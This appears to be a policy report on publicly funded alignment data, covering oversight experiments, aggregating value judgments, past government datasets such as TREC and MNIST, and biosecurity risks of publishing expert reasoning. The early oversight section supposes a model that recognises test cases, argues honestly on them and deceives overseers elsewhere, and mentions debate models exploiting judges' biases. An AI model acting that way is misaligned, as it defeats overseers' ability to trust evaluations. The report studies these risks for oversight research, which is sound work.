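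The models in these experiments were probably not very good at deceiving people. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants gave the right answer in 72 conversations about questions that the model had got wrong. In 40 of these conversations, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model that stayed consistent. Models trained to debate against human judges can also learn to exploit the judges' biases.

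Experiments in which one AI system oversees another suggest that oversight gets harder as the gap in ability widens. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that tested oversight in four games, including debate. At a fixed gap, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but it succeeded less often in every game as the overseen system grew stronger.

Researchers could look for the same trend in people by repeating the shared experiment with each new model, on fresh cases of the same kind. If overseers caught 60 percent of the first model's errors, 50 percent of the second's and 40 percent of the third's, developers would have a warning before they relied on the method for something important. A steady 60 percent would be less reassuring than it seemed, because a model that could recognise the test cases might argue honestly on those and deceive its overseers elsewhere.

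## Collecting judgments about values

Researchers can score an oversight experiment when specialists have settled the answers. Many of the judgments needed for value learning, such as whether a stroke is worse than a second bleed, have no settled answer. When people disagree about values, there may be no mistake to find, so the result depends on whom the researchers ask and how they combine the responses.

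### How an average can hide a group

Suppose a hospital gives dying patients an AI assistant and asks 100 people to vote on two rules for how it should offer comfort. Under the first, the assistant speaks in secular terms unless the patient mentions religion. Under the second, it begins by asking whether faith matters to the patient. Voters may approve both rules, one, or neither.

| | Secular rule | Ask-first rule |
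|---|---|---|
| 70 less religious people | 63 approve (90%) | 42 approve (60%) |
| 30 devout people | 3 approve (10%) | 18 approve (60%) |
| Everyone | 66% | 60% |

If the hospital keeps only the totals, it will choose the secular rule, which 27 of the 30 devout people did not approve. A reward model trained on the pooled votes would favour the same rule, and nobody examining the data later could tell that one group had rejected it.

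With the group labels, the hospital can calculate what Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, call group-aware consensus. For a statement s, it is the product of the approval rates in each group:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s) × …

The secular rule scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the ask-first rule scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the ask-first rule now ranks higher. The labels also allow other choices, such as a different default for each group.

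Multiplying the groups' approval rates has its own bias, because a small group counts as much as a large one. If all 90 people in one group approve a rule but only one of the 10 in the other does, the rule scores 0.1. The score also depends on the number of groups. A rule with 90 percent approval in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five. Keeping the labels shows how each method of combining votes would affect different people, but it doesn't settle which method to use.

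### The main public collections

Researchers have already published several large collections of judgments about values. Kirk, a researcher at Oxford, led the team behind PRISM, which is described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). Huang and colleagues, from Anthropic and the research group Collective Intelligence Project, used public votes to write principles for training a model. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey about the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave.

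Two other collections focus on how values differ between and within countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) turned an existing survey of people's values into training data.

| Collection | People | How researchers chose them | What the people did |
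|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | English-speaking online workers, including UK and US samples matched to the census | Held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Matched to the population on age, gender, income and location; all had some familiarity with generative AI | Proposed principles and cast 38,252 votes on them |
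| OpenAI's survey | About 1,000, living in 19 countries | Had to read English; about a third lived in the US | Each ranked four answers to between 5 and 20 prompts |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Hired through a labelling platform; a subset of 2,215 is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | Made 233,319 comparisons |
| PLURAL | 2,000 from 20 countries | 100 per country, drawn from nationally representative surveys | Answered survey questions, from which AI models wrote about 500,000 comparisons |

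Huang and colleagues let participants vote on each other's proposals, then grouped the participants by how they voted and found two groups. They kept statements with a consensus score of at least 0.723, equivalent to about 85 percent approval in each group. They set that threshold so that the public list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

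They then trained two models that differed only in their list of principles. The model with the public's list showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge. But they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its principles, and they left the models to handle conflicts between principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also points out that the process is still a kind of majority rule. Grouping people by their votes protects a minority only if its members vote differently often enough to form their own group.

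OpenAI had a reasoning model apply the Model Spec to rank the same answers its participants had ranked. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often participants agreed with each other. The model had also been trained on human preferences, so it may have matched people for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

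### Who answers, and what they can choose

In PRISM, the models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small sample choose one model for everybody. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the US sample tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45 percent of the time when people saw it alongside others.

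PRISM itself is unbalanced. Agarwal and colleagues note that over 65 percent of its participants are white and over 40 percent come from the UK or the US. Researchers can give underrepresented people more weight, but the results become less precise. Suppose a region has 20 percent of the population but supplies only 50 of 1,000 respondents. If researchers count each of the 50 four times and reduce everyone else's weight to match, the sample is only as precise as a balanced one of about 680. Weighting also can't represent a group that has no members in the sample.

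The Collective Intelligence Project also runs Global Dialogues, a repeated survey about AI with about 1,000 people a round from 50 to 70 countries. The group's *Democracy and AI* calls it "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) compared the survey's first seven rounds with the world's population. The sample was close to perfect on gender and good by continent. But by country, gender and age together, it scored 0.34 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and a well-chosen sample of 1,000 could reach 0.79. The survey could still be the most representative, since other surveys may do worse.

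A larger sample doesn't fix this. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews with people in 159 countries and 70 languages, but all of them used Claude, so it left out people who avoid AI or can't get access to it.

The usefulness of people's judgments depends as much on the answers they can choose from as on who is asked. Zhang and colleagues had YouGov recruit 15,000 people, a nationally representative sample in each of five countries, to choose between answers that reflected different values. They tested 21 models on the same prompts. In English, the models leaned so consistently towards secular and individualist answers that they matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a model asked for four answers produced none that favoured tradition, or none that favoured security. If all four answers are secular, a devout person's choice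 shows only which one she dislikes least.

Zhang and colleagues asked one model to write four answers that represented diverse values, instead of sampling four answers independently. Models trained on the varied answers beat the original model about 70 to 90 percent of the time, while models trained on independently sampled answers barely moved towards a target set of values. An AI judge both picked the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but not that real people preferred the new models. Community Alignment uses the varied answers, and for 2,582 prompts at least ten people judged the same set, so researchers can separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts.

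PLURAL avoids the recruitment problem by starting with the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 156,658 people in 92 countries, many of them interviewed face to face. Agarwal and colleagues kept the questions about what people ought to do and dropped those about what the world is like or how people live. AI models then wrote realistic dilemmas, each with one answer meant to match the respondent's survey replies and another meant to contradict them.

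The AI-written comparisons preserved some of the differences between countries in the survey replies. A simple program could guess which of five countries a respondent came from with 89 percent accuracy using the replies and 78 percent using the comparisons. Agarwal and colleagues also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which of two models' answers was more typical of their country, and the participants tended to choose answers from models trained on PLURAL. But no survey respondent saw the dilemmas written on their behalf. A farmer who told an interviewer that obedience matters in children might reject the parenting advice that a model derived from that answer.

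### Whether people's answers reveal their values

The farmer's case illustrates a general problem. PRISM participants first rated how important various qualities were in an AI system, then rated actual answers on the same qualities, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain the weak correlation, so it doesn't prove that people misreport their values. Still, a developer would get different training signals from the survey and the conversations. Because Kirk and colleagues collected both from the same people, others can study the gap, as *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) does with 29,347 rated answers from 1,396 of the participants.

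People also use the same word for different things. About half of PRISM's participants asked for truthfulness when they described their ideal AI in their own words. Some meant answers with sources, some expert opinion, and some a willingness to state unpopular views. A single score for truthfulness would combine requests that can conflict.

Even a sincere and clear preference may be a poor guide. Kirk and colleagues point out that people may want things that harm others or themselves, such as an AI that behaves like a human companion. OpenAI's participants judged each answer separately, without weighing one principle against another. Someone might rank a permissive answer about sexual content first, then change her mind after considering that children use the same product.

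Stated preferences can show that a default offends a large group, help set a model's tone, and provide test cases on which most people in every group agree. But they are not enough to train a system to act on human values in unfamiliar, high-stakes situations, because participants have never faced those choices and may not have thought about them. Better data would record a person's first answer, her answer after hearing the arguments against it, and her answer a month later. If the three differ, a developer should not treat any of them as her settled view.

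### What experts can and cannot settle

Expert judgment can still answer part of most value-laden questions. Two of the three physicians in the earlier disagreement would restart the man's blood thinner after one week, and the third would wait two. Suppose they agree that restarting after one week carries a 6 percent risk of a second bleed and a 1 percent risk of a stroke, and that waiting two weeks carries a 3 percent risk of a bleed and a 2 percent risk of a stroke. If the man considers a stroke w times as bad as a bleed, the expected harm is 6 + w for one week and 3 + 2w for two, so one week is better if w is above 3.

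The physicians are the right people to estimate the four risks. They can also describe life after a stroke, which the man may not know about, and explain what their profession requires, such as getting his consent. But their medical training gives them no special authority over w, and a label that records only "restart after one week" doesn't show what value they gave w. A better form would have physicians estimate the risks and patients, including people who have had strokes, compare the harms.

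Professional duties raise questions for both experts and the public. A lawyer can say what confidentiality rules require of her, but whether an AI system should follow the same rules is a question for the public as well.

Experts can also turn vague public principles into usable rules. In a talk published as OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024), Kevin Feng of the University of Washington tested the instruction to consider "both sides" of political issues on a question comparing the Green Party's climate policy with those of three other Canadian parties. The instruction fails because the question has four sides. In his project, experts judged concrete cases like this and used their judgments to write more precise policies. This works well for finding gaps in a rule, but experts' votes should count no more than anyone else's in choosing the rule's purpose.

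### Whether a government should collect this data

Cost is a weaker argument for public funding here than for expert tasks. Paying PRISM's 1,500 participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes cost about £15,750 before fees. Companies have also been willing to share data, with OpenAI and Meta publishing their datasets and Anthropic's project releasing its votes.

Supporters of a government role can point to who controls the process. OpenAI chose the prompts, decided internally which changes to adopt, and did not check the final proposals with participants. A public body could publish its questions, sampling plan and reasons in advance. It could also reach people whom online recruiters miss. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to test their models in Malaysia and Zimbabwe but could not find enough participants on Prolific. Trained interviewers who visit homes could reach such people, but they cost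 far more than an online survey.

Opponents object that a state should not produce an official record of its citizens' values. The government would choose the questions, and slightly different wording can change which answer gets a majority. A later government could cite the average as the national view and press companies to train their models to match it, putting pressure on minorities through a tool used by millions. An ordinary opinion survey poses less of this risk because nobody uses it to decide how a machine answers questions about religion or abortion.

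The other objection is that experts would crowd out everyone else. For a programme that already pays physicians to grade 10,000 cases, adding a question about what patients should value is easier than recruiting patients. The physicians' answers would then appear in the same file as their medical judgments and seem equally authoritative.

Public opinion doesn't clearly favour either side. Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of 51,993 Americans, in which 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. But only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about AI, compared with 43 percent for independent experts and 15 percent for AI companies. The trust question was about decisions rather than data collection, but the answers suggest that many people would distrust a dataset run by a ministry.

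The objections apply strongly to a government that combines the answers into one list of approved values. They apply much less to a government that pays several independent teams to collect answers, then publishes each person's verdict, reasons and group with enough privacy protection that nobody can identify the person. Different researchers could then combine the same answers in different ways and compare the results. Companies would still decide what their models do, as OpenAI does now, but outsiders could show which groups had rejected a rule before a company adopted it.

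## Earlier government datasets and evaluations that shaped AI research

AI researchers have long competed on shared datasets, and a government might publish people's judgments about values for the same purpose. American agencies paid for shared data on speech, text, handwriting and proteins, and companies later built products on the results. These programmes are the best evidence that a modest amount of public money can steer a field. However, most of them had advantages that alignment data lacks, so it is easy to draw the wrong lessons from them.

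### Speech recognition

In 1971 ARPA, the US Defense Department research agency now called DARPA, began funding the development of computer systems that could understand continuous speech. Lawrence Roberts, who ran its computing office, wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone. According to a National Academies history of computing research, his advisers recommended 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years to groups at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and several other places, and planned a second five years.

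DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme began without a full plan for its final test. Harpy, a Carnegie Mellon system, came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but researchers and officials argued about how DARPA had conducted the tests. Some DARPA managers concluded that the programme had failed. The agency cancelled the second phase and stopped funding speech understanding research for about ten years.

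When DARPA returned to speech research in the mid-1980s, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests in advance. *Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) describes this arrangement, known as the common-task method. Several teams work on the same problem with the same data, and a neutral body scores their systems by rules set beforehand. The teams then meet, explain what they changed and how much each change helped, and revise the goals for the next round. For speech, the neutral body was the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

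The usual score was the word error rate. If a system substitutes S words, drops D words and inserts I extra ones in a passage of N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

If a physician dictates "restart the blood thinner after one week" and the system writes "restart the blood dinner after week", it has replaced one of the seven words and dropped another, so its error rate is 2/7, or 29 percent. The formula is crude because it counts harmless and dangerous errors equally. But two careful typists would produce almost the same correct transcript, so the teams had little to argue about.

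The annual tests attracted laboratories from outside DARPA's own contractors, including AT&T and Cambridge University. Participants quickly adopted whatever had scored best, and the techniques soon reached products. The 1971 programme, which DARPA had judged a failure, also contributed, though an assessment after five years would have missed this. James and Janet Baker had worked on it at Carnegie Mellon, where they pioneered a statistical approach to recognising speech. They later founded Dragon Systems, which won the first of several DARPA contracts in 1986 and released a dictation program with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997.

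The common-task method can also narrow research. If every team copies last year's winner, few will pursue an idea that would score badly for its first three years. The National Academies history suggests that DARPA's approach may have had this effect. Narrowing would matter more in alignment, where nobody yet knows which approach is right.

### The Linguistic Data Consortium

A common task needs somebody to store the data, handle licences and distribute copies. In the early 1990s even the largest companies struggled to afford enough speech and text data, and university groups risked being excluded. DARPA invited proposals for a central distributor and chose the University of Pennsylvania, which opened the Linguistic Data Consortium in 1992. Penn Current's *Legislation Releases Linguistic Treasure Trove to Penn Researchers* (1997) puts the initial grant at $5 million. DARPA required the consortium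 to support itself within five years, and according to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *LDC Timeline* (2013), membership and licence fees covered its operations by 1995.

The fees for a public dataset pay only for its distribution. Cieri, Reed and colleagues (2012), in *Twenty Years of Language Resource Development and Distribution*, explain that the research programmes that need new data pay to create it. The Linguistic Data Consortium charges universities $2,400 for a standard membership, which includes up to 16 new datasets a year, and charges companies $24,000. Making one dataset costs more than a year's membership, and in many cases 10 to 1,000 times more, which at the university price is $24,000 to $2.4 million.

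An archive of alignment data could probably cover its hosting costs in the same way. A government would still have to pay the physicians for 10,000 graded treatment plans, and pay again when the plans went out of date.

By 2012 the consortium had sent out about 84,000 copies of its datasets to some 3,100 organisations in 70 countries. Its staff had found about 8,000 academic papers that referred to its data after searching for only 55 percent of the titles. These are large numbers for a $5 million start, but the $5 million excludes the much larger sums that agencies spent on the data. It is also unclear how many of those papers researchers would have written with other data.

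The consortium needed a change in the law to add Voice of America broadcasts to its collection. For decades, the US government could not distribute them inside the country, because Congress did not want presidents to use the station to influence voters at home. Researchers wanted the recordings because the station put out the same broadcast in 52 languages. In 1996 Congress let the consortium have them for five years. No vendor could have sold this material, and governments may hold similar material on alignment, possibly including the AI Security Institute's records of testing unreleased models, if the developers agreed to publication.

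### The Text Retrieval Conference

Search is a closer parallel to alignment because people have to judge whether the results are good. Until 1991, researchers tested search methods on small collections, and groups' results were hard to compare. The largest popular collection had about 12,000 documents. DARPA then asked NIST to build one with around a million documents. Donna Harman, a NIST researcher, persuaded DARPA to let outsiders use it too, and in 1992 NIST held the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), with about 750,000 documents. Each collection came with a set of information requests and people's judgments of which documents were relevant to each request.

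Nobody could read 750,000 documents for every request, so NIST had people judge only the documents that the competing teams ranked highest. If 30 teams each submit their top 100 documents for a request, people judge at most 3,000, and fewer where the lists overlap. Documents that no team submitted count as irrelevant, so a later system that finds a relevant one among them may score lower than it should.

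The same method could make better use of experts' time in alignment. Many people and AI models could propose flaws in a safety assessment, and specialists would judge only those proposals. But this would miss any flaw that none of them proposed, and Bowkis and colleagues worry most about those flaws.

NIST commissioned an economic study of TREC from the research institute RTI International. In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) put the cost to NIST and its partners at $29 million from 1991 to 2009, or about $1.5 million a year. They estimated that researchers gained $105 million, or $153 million if the survey results are extended to organisations that did not take part. Discounting at 7 percent a year, they calculated a return of $3.35 to $5.07 for each dollar spent.

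These figures come from a survey that asked researchers what TREC was worth to them. Rowe and colleagues received 404 responses, 93 from the United States, and 91 of those 93 respondents had used TREC's collections. Users can easily overstate what something is worth to them when they don't have to pay the amount they name. Still, researchers would have had to exaggerate the benefits more than threefold for TREC to have cost more than it was worth, so it was probably a good investment even if the exact return is unreliable.

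The study's claim about web search is much weaker. Survey respondents credited TREC with 32 percent of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009, and from this Rowe and colleagues calculated that it had saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours. But Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told them that TREC mattered less to web search from the early 2000s, when search companies began using larger collections than TREC's. Most of the period covered by the estimate came after that. An alignment dataset that takes two years to build could also become less useful, because developers replace their models every few months.

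### Proteins and handwritten digits

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, determined by experiment. It opened in 1971, and American, European and Japanese funders support it. It holds the results of more than 200,000 experiments by thousands of researchers, according to *Kickstarting Collaborative, AI-Ready Datasets in the Life Sciences with Government-funded Projects* (DeBenedictis, Andrew and Kelly, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, a US policy organisation. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein shapes, on the archive. The archive's total cost is hard to state because most of the money went on laboratory work that funders wanted for other reasons.

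A separate contest showed how good the predictions were. Since 1994, the organisers of CASP (the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) have asked laboratories every two years for proteins whose shapes they have worked out but not yet published. Teams predict the shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experiments. The main score averages the percentages of a protein's building blocks that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre):

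GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4.

The CASP protein structure prediction contest scores predictions by averaging the percentages of a protein's residues placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimentally determined positions. A prediction that places 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent of residues within those distances scores about 84. At the fourteenth contest, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, which is close to experimental accuracy.

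The archive and the contest made AlphaFold possible, but DeepMind also needed large databases of genetic sequences, a great deal of computing power and a strong research team. The archive took half a century to build, although DeBenedictis and colleagues argue that a planned project could collect comparable data faster and more cheaply.

NIST's handwriting data had a similar unplanned success on a smaller scale. NIST collected handwritten digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students to help develop machines that read forms. It proposed training systems on the employees' writing and testing them on the students' messier writing, so a low score might reflect the change of writers rather than a weakness in the method. Because NIST had released the data, Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges could correct this flaw by mixing the two groups to make MNIST, a set of 60,000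 training digits and 10,000 test digits. For many years it was the standard first test for image recognition. Good methods soon got more than 99 percent of the digits right, and after that the test was of little use for comparing them.

### Which conditions alignment data would meet

A government can reproduce some of the conditions behind these successes by keeping test cases hidden, running a contest every year and funding it for a decade. Neutral management is harder. NIST had no system of its own in the speech contests, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers help pay for the Alignment Project, and a contest on alignment would partly test their models. A public body could take their money and still choose the cases and publish the results without asking them.

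Of these conditions, alignment research most often lacks a clear score. Researchers can score speech recognition by counting wrong words and protein structure prediction by measuring the distance between predicted and actual positions, but nobody can yet measure whether a safety assessment of an advanced AI system is correct. The speech and protein programmes are therefore weak evidence of whether public data would improve such assessments.

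TREC is more encouraging because its scores came from people's judgments. Ellen Voorhees of NIST later found that the judges often disagreed about documents, but that replacing one judge's verdicts with another's barely changed the ranking of the search systems. That result is reassuring only if judges make different mistakes. If they had all wrongly favoured long documents, the ranking would have been just as stable but would have favoured the wrong systems. Judges are likely to share mistakes like this on tasks that are hard to verify.

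When specialists have settled the answers, the share of cases that non-specialists get right gives experiments on oversight methods a clear score. A government could run these experiments as a common task. Teams would submit methods, such as a form of debate or a way of presenting a model's argument, and a neutral body would recruit the judges and test every method on the same hidden cases. The history of government evaluations supports public funding most directly for experiments of this kind.

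A CASP for alignment research is also possible. Laboratories could submit the designs of experiments they had finished but not yet published, and teams of people and AI systems would predict the results. Such a contest could even test the ability to combine evidence. Suppose ten experiments depend on the same theory, which has an 80 percent chance of being right. If it is right, all ten will succeed, and if it is wrong, all ten will fail. One team treats the experiments as independent and gives each an 80 percent chance. A better team also gives each 80 percent but recognises that they will succeed or fail together. Scoring each experiment separately would leave the two teams tied. If P is the probability that a team gave to the whole set of results, the organisers could instead use

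score = −ln P,

where lower is better. If all ten succeed, the team that assumed independence scores 2.2 and the better team 0.2. If all ten fail, they score 16.1 and 1.6. Reviewers who treat ten papers with a shared assumption as independent would do badly in such a contest, and they would find out. It would not show whether the experiments reveal anything about how a dangerous system would behave.

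Another reason for caution is that DARPA and NIST sped up work that researchers and companies already wanted to do, whereas supporters of public alignment data want to push a field in a direction that companies undervalue. The agencies also filled an obvious gap, since no other organisation was building large test collections for search in the early 1990s. Today, public money would probably add less to the kinds of expert data that AI companies already buy.

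The history also supports critics who worry about advancing AI capabilities. DARPA's tests quickly moved the best techniques into commercial products, as the agency intended. A common task on oversight methods would spread successful methods just as fast, which would be unwelcome if a method worked by persuading judges instead of catching errors. People also tend to remember the programmes that worked. Nobody has counted the public datasets that researchers ignored, so the success rate of new ones is unknown.

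### Possible hosts

The table lists existing bodies that could host part of an alignment dataset, so a government would not have to build an archive from scratch. The details of the three medical collections come from the Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons*.

| Host | Country | Who pays | Relevant experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic Data Consortium | US | Members, with agencies funding new data | Licensing, paid annotators, withheld test data |
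| NIST | US | Federal government | Neutral scoring and repeated contests |
| Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center | US | A federal health institute, with a philanthropic grant | Medical images linked to patients' outcomes |
| INSIGHT | UK | National Health Service, after a government start-up grant | 35 million eye images in a secure research environment |
| AIDA Data Hub | Sweden | Members | Medical research data with computing and storage |

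The Linguistic Data Consortium already does most of the work that an archive of expert judgments would require. According to Cieri and colleagues, about 1,000 annotators have used its online system to make roughly 10 million annotations. But its expertise is in language, and it would have to recruit physicians and alignment researchers. The medical collections could supply real cases with known outcomes, which would help specialists determine the correct answers, though none was set up to record people overseeing AI systems. The AI Security Institute knows the subject best, but its main work is testing models and funding research.

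Whichever host a government chose, it would need to provide long-term funding. Congress set aside $1.5 billion over ten years from 2016 for All of Us, a health-data programme run by the US National Institutes of Health. That is an unusually long commitment, and it ends this year.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

DeBenedictis and colleagues want the US government to fund life sciences datasets in two stages. Awards of $1 million to $5 million would pay scientists to identify a useful dataset, agree on quality standards and test the collection method. Awards of $10 million to $50 million would then pay to collect the datasets that passed the first stage. Several sites would collect the data under one central plan, so that a problem at one site would not ruin the whole set, and a subsidised host would keep it available permanently. Scientists could ask to delay release by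 a year or two while they applied for patents or published papers. Other research grants would pay out in instalments that depended on depositing data. Alignment funders could copy this rule without creating a new programme.

The proposal is not about alignment, but the amounts fit the budgets worked out earlier. A first-stage award could cover both the 1,000 cases graded by three physicians each and the shared oversight experiment, and leave money for instructions, software and management. A second-stage award could cover the 10,000 harder tasks, but 100,000 such tasks would cost more than the largest award.

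The two stages would also guard against the main danger of a large dataset, which is that nobody uses it. DeBenedictis and colleagues judge a dataset's value by whether researchers can train meaningful new models on it, which makes sense for proteins. For alignment, that test would favour hard tasks with trusted answers over records of people being misled, because the hard tasks train capabilities most directly. An alignment funder would need a different test, such as whether several independent groups commit to running an oversight experiment on the pilot cases before anyone pays for more cases.

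## Hazards of expert reasoning data in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

Publishing graded treatment plans carries little danger, because better medical answers mostly help patients. Expert judgments about viruses, toxic chemicals or hacking are harder to release safely. They could help overseers catch an AI system's most harmful mistakes, but anyone could also train a model on them, and the experts' written reasons are probably the most dangerous part.

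### Why reasons can be more dangerous than facts

A published guideline might tell a physician to restart a blood thinner after about a week. A physician's written reasoning would also include what she would check first, why she rejected a plan that looked sensible, and which early signs would make her change course. People usually learn this practical judgment, called tacit knowledge, through years of supervised work and seldom write it down. *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, from the pandemic-prevention non-profit SecureBio, explains that success in science often depends on tacit knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the difficulty of acquiring it has limited the number of people who could misuse dangerous viruses.

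Advice on avoiding mistakes matters more as a procedure gets longer. A beginner who gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 80 percent of the time has about an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting all ten right. If an expert's notes raise the success rate to 90 percent a step, that chance rises to about 35 percent, even if no single note contains a secret.

The reason to fund a programme that pays experts to write down what they have never written before is that it produces new information, but that information is also what makes the programme dangerous. Repeating textbook facts adds little risk because they are already public.

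### Two tests that experts built

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is the best-documented case of experts publishing material on all three fields. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 multiple-choice questions, with 1,520 on biosecurity, 2,225 on cybersecurity and 412 on chemistry. The set cost more than $200,000, or about $48 a question. The questions cover material that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself, so a high score suggests that a model may have the dangerous knowledge too.

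At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team dropped any questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. Lawyers reviewed the set under US export rules before publication.

The team withheld 122 biosecurity questions, about 7 percent of those it would otherwise have published, and used them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from the models. Harmless questions can therefore be used in place of hazardous ones, at least for measuring the models of 2024.

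The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting, so it is closer to the written reasons that a public dataset would contain. Chow's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reports that its builders came from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and a Brazilian university. They worked with 57 virologists to write 322 questions, each of which requires the person or model to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. The format helps to explain the low scores, since random guessing on a list of ten statements would succeed about once in a thousand tries.

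The Virology Capabilities Test had a narrower release than WMDP. According to an Anthropic document quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, the test is shared among major laboratories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its release was narrow even though it excludes explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model. A narrow release also keeps the answers out of training data.

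### Whether AI help makes novices more capable

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with computer-based biology tasks. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, and 47 people with science backgrounds did coding tasks. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the eight tests without AI, and novices with AI outscored them on three of those four. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. About 90 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

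A laboratory study gave a much less alarming result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that modelled the production of a virus, using a harmless one. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models of mid-2025 with some safety filters switched off. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

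So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

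These studies are compatible, because carrying out an experiment takes much more than a correct answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

Written expert reasoning could remove some of these obstacles. A model that had learned how specialists diagnose failures might ask a beginner the right questions and notice its own bad advice, but it still couldn't give the beginner manual skill. Neither study tested a model trained on expert reasoning, so nobody knows how much danger such data would add.

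The models in both studies are also out of date. A model that SecureBio has since tested before its release scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any other it had examined. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could give well-resourced attackers significant help, but that it had not reached Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. These are the companies' own judgments, but they have commercial reasons not to exaggerate their products' dangers.

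### Removing hazardous text from training data

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing the relevant text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. Their strictest filter searched for key terms and removed about 8 percent of documents. Filtering did not lower the models' scores on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards.

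Filtering did not help when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, because a model that knew little about the subject could still answer well from the passage. This is a serious problem for a public dataset, because someone could misuse it by pasting the experts' reasons into a prompt, without training a model.

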